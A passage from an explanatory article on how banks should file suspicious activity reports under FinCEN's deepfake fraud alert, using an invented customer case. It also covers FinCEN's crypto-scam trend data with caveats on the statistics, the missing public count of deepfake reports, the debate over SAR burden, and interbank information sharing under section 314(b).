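FinCEN asks banks to put "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in field 2 of the form, a short note to FinCEN, and in the narrative, where the bank explains what happened. It also asks them to add to the narrative any key term for the underlying fraud. Here that would be "BEC FRAUD", FinCEN's listed key term for email compromise. If the money had come from the victim of a crypto investment scam, the second term would be "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING".

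The first term records how the criminal got the account, and the second records where the money came from. A report with both terms will turn up in a search for either, so adding the totals for different terms would count some reports twice.

The form also has boxes for types of suspicious activity, but the deepfake alert does not specify which ones banks should tick. FinCEN's July 2026 alert on student aid fraud specifies field 34(z), "Fraud – Other", and Orrick (2026), a law firm, notes that filers should write "Federal Student Aid Fraud" in the text box beside it. FinCEN (2023) had used the same field for crypto investment scams, with the description "Pig Butchering".

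Without such an instruction, one bank might reasonably report our invented customer under "other" fraud and another under false documentation. The key term is then the only standard label the two reports share. If a bank leaves it out, analysts have to search the narratives for words like "deepfake" or "AI-generated", and they will miss a report that mentions only a fake licence.

A useful narrative describes the events in order, with dates and amounts, and names the building company, the exchange and the address that received the crypto. It lists the customer's email address, phone number, IP addresses and device, since the same criminal may have used them at another bank. It also explains how staff found the matching face and on which site. An investigator can do very little with a narrative that states only that the customer's identification "appears to be a deepfake."

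The bank should also state in its report what it doesn't know. In this case, staff have good evidence that AI made the face, but not that it made the rest of the licence. The bank has to keep the report's supporting documents for five years, and it should save a copy of the gallery page, which may be gone by the time an investigator asks for it.

The rules for this filing have changed little since the alert. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators published *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* explains that the answers did not change the underlying legal requirements. Two of them would still save our bank some work. After filing, it does not have to separately review the account just to see whether the suspicious activity has continued,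 although its ordinary monitoring goes on. If it decides not to file, it does not have to write down why.

SARs contain only the cases in which the bank remained suspicious, so nobody can work out a red flag's error rate from them. If staff cleared a customer because the face in the gallery only resembled his, a written record of that decision would be evidence of how often a gallery match is a false alarm, but the SARs would not include it.

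### A key term that produced results

Daniels (2024) described FinCEN's alerts and key terms to Congress, using the example of crypto investment scams that begin with an online courtship. FinCEN created a key term for these scams on 8 September 2023. Almost exactly three years later, it published a trend analysis of them and a new alert.

FinCEN analysed 33,904 reports filed between that day and the end of 2025, covering about $12.7 billion in financial activity. Money services businesses, mostly connected to digital assets, filed 18,568 of them, and banks and other depository institutions filed 13,810, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them*. The banks' reports involved more money, $6.4 billion compared with $5.5 billion.

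The two groups had seen different parts of the same scams. Crypto businesses could see customers sending money to addresses linked to scammers, and sometimes many victims paying the same address. Banks could see how victims raised the money. On the advice of someone he believed was a romantic partner, one customer withdrew nearly $150,000 from a retirement account, opened a line of credit against his home, took out a personal loan and refinanced his mortgage. To a bank looking only at his last transfer, he would have appeared to be moving his own money.

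The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described the $12.7 billion as stolen, but FinCEN did not. A SAR can cover an attempted payment, and PYMNTS reports that banks sometimes talked customers out of paying or recalled the money in time. The same money can also be counted twice. If a victim moves $50,000 from a bank to an exchange and then to a scammer, both firms may report it, and unless FinCEN matched the two reports, its total would include $100,000 for a $50,000 loss. But the total also excludes scams that no institution noticed.

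The growth figures need similar care because an average of monthly changes can exaggerate a trend. Reports rose by an average of 10.9% a month and the sums involved by 18%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026). Steady growth of 10.9% a month would more than triple the number of reports in a year. But if reports go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes of +50% and −33% average about +8%, even though the number of reports is the same as at the start.

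Some of the increase probably also came from banks learning to use the term. FinCEN began its count on the day it introduced "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING", when few compliance departments could have known about it. Any count of deepfake reports that starts in November 2024 will have the same problem.

FinCEN counted far more reports of elder financial exploitation. It issued an advisory with a key term in June 2022 and received more than 155,000 related reports over the following year, involving more than $27 billion. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, FinCEN's analysis included reports in which the filer had either used the term or ticked the form's box for elder financial exploitation. A bank employee who had never read the advisory could still tick the box. The form has no box for deepfakes, so analysts would lack this second way of finding reports.

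### No count for deepfakes

FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of reports tagged "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD". As of June 2026, its page of trend analyses listed none on deepfakes, and the September analysis was about crypto scams.

Testimony to Congress by FinCEN's director has not filled the gap. *Statement by FinCEN Director Andrea M. Gacki*, from September 2025, names AI-enabled fraud among the crimes that had together cost Americans millions or even billions of dollars, but gives no separate figure for it. *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki* (Gacki, 2026), delivered to the same subcommittee in July, is mainly about fraud. The law-firm summary by Financial Services Perspectives (2026) cites several numbers from that testimony, including nearly $2 billion in stolen money that FinCEN has helped to intercept for 5,790 victims since 2015, but none for deepfakes.

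FinCEN's delay in publishing an analysis of deepfake reports is not unusual so far. The deepfake alert was two years old in November 2026. FinCEN published analyses about 18 months after its alert on stolen checks, 22 months after the one on elder exploitation and 36 months after the one on crypto scams. But many terms on FinCEN's list have never led to a published analysis, and the deepfake term may not either.

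Until FinCEN publishes information from the tagged reports, nobody outside government can tell whether the increase it described in 2024 has continued, or compare how often banks report the alert's two kinds of scheme. The red flags don't cover impersonated executives. That omission would be easier to defend if nearly all the tagged reports concern fake customers, but would look like a serious mistake if many concern impersonation. The narratives should also show which signs first made banks suspicious. This would be very useful to a bank deciding whether to pay for detection software, which at present has to rely on vendors and laboratory tests.

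Perhaps few banks use the term. FinCEN could settle that question by publishing a single number, without revealing anything about an investigation.

### Whether the reports are worth filing

The missing count matters to a larger argument about SARs. Institutions filed more than 4.1 million of them in 2025. Crypto-scam reports averaged under 15,000 a year over the period FinCEN studied, which would be fewer than one in 250 at the 2025 volume. That helps explain why analysts want a search term and why banks ask what happens to the other reports.

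At a hearing in September 2025, the subcommittee's chairman, Warren Davidson, complained that the Bank Secrecy Act had become "a bloated surveillance machine", as ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN director questioned by lawmakers on regulatory burden, BOI collection* (2025) reported. Banks complain more specifically that they rarely learn whether a report helped anyone. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, the members that kept track said a median of about 4% of their SARs had led to a law enforcement inquiry.

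The 4% figure understates how much the reports are used. An investigator can search the database, read a SAR and open a case without calling the bank that filed it. A report may also become useful only when a second one arrives with the same phone number, perhaps years later. But defenders of the system can't say what the true figure is, and it is hard to justify millions of reports a year with benefits that nobody has measured.

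FinCEN's best evidence that suspicious activity reports (SARs) are useful is its cryptocurrency analysis, which linked drained retirement accounts to the addresses where the money ended up. No single bank could have made that link. The analysis supports the value of reports that analysts can find and compare. It is much weaker support for reports that banks file defensively, with no key term and a vague narrative, because they fear criticism from an examiner. A well-written deepfake SAR should be useful in principle, but FinCEN has not yet shown publicly that it has used one.

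Gacki has accepted part of the criticism, saying in the 2025 testimony that FinCEN was looking at ways to simplify SARs, including better forms. A new form would be an obvious chance to add a box for AI-generated media. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on anti-money-laundering programmes would have examiners put more weight on whether a bank's programme works in practice, and Financial Services Perspectives advises banks to concentrate on their most valuable SARs rather than on practices that increase the number filed. Banks would still have to report a $46,000 fraud.

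The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns against cutting reports without building anything better. It would reduce the reporting burden through improvements such as authoritative identity verification and machine-readable intelligence that institutions can share. Identity verification would help more with deepfakes than any change to the SAR. The quality of the picture would hardly have mattered if our bank could have asked the state whether it had ever issued that licence with that face on it.

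### Sharing between banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also lets financial institutions share information directly with one another about possible money laundering or terrorist activity, and protects them from liability when they do. Taking part is voluntary, but each institution has to register with FinCEN and check that the other has registered too. FinCEN encouraged banks to use this provision when it published the crypto analysis, and by July 2026 it had also issued guidance on sharing fraud information in real time.

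In the invented case, the bank could tell the exchange and the building company's bank about the gallery face, the phone number and the device on the same day it found them. It could not send them the SAR or reveal that one exists. If another bank had an account with the same face under a different name, both banks would learn weeks before the filing deadline that the face was being used under two names, which neither could tell from its own file.

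Sharing suspicions quickly can also spread mistakes. If one bank wrongly suspects a customer, several others may become wary of him, and confidentiality rules prevent anyone from telling him about any SAR behind it. A bank that shares a suspicion should therefore include the evidence, so that the next bank can examine the photograph for itself.
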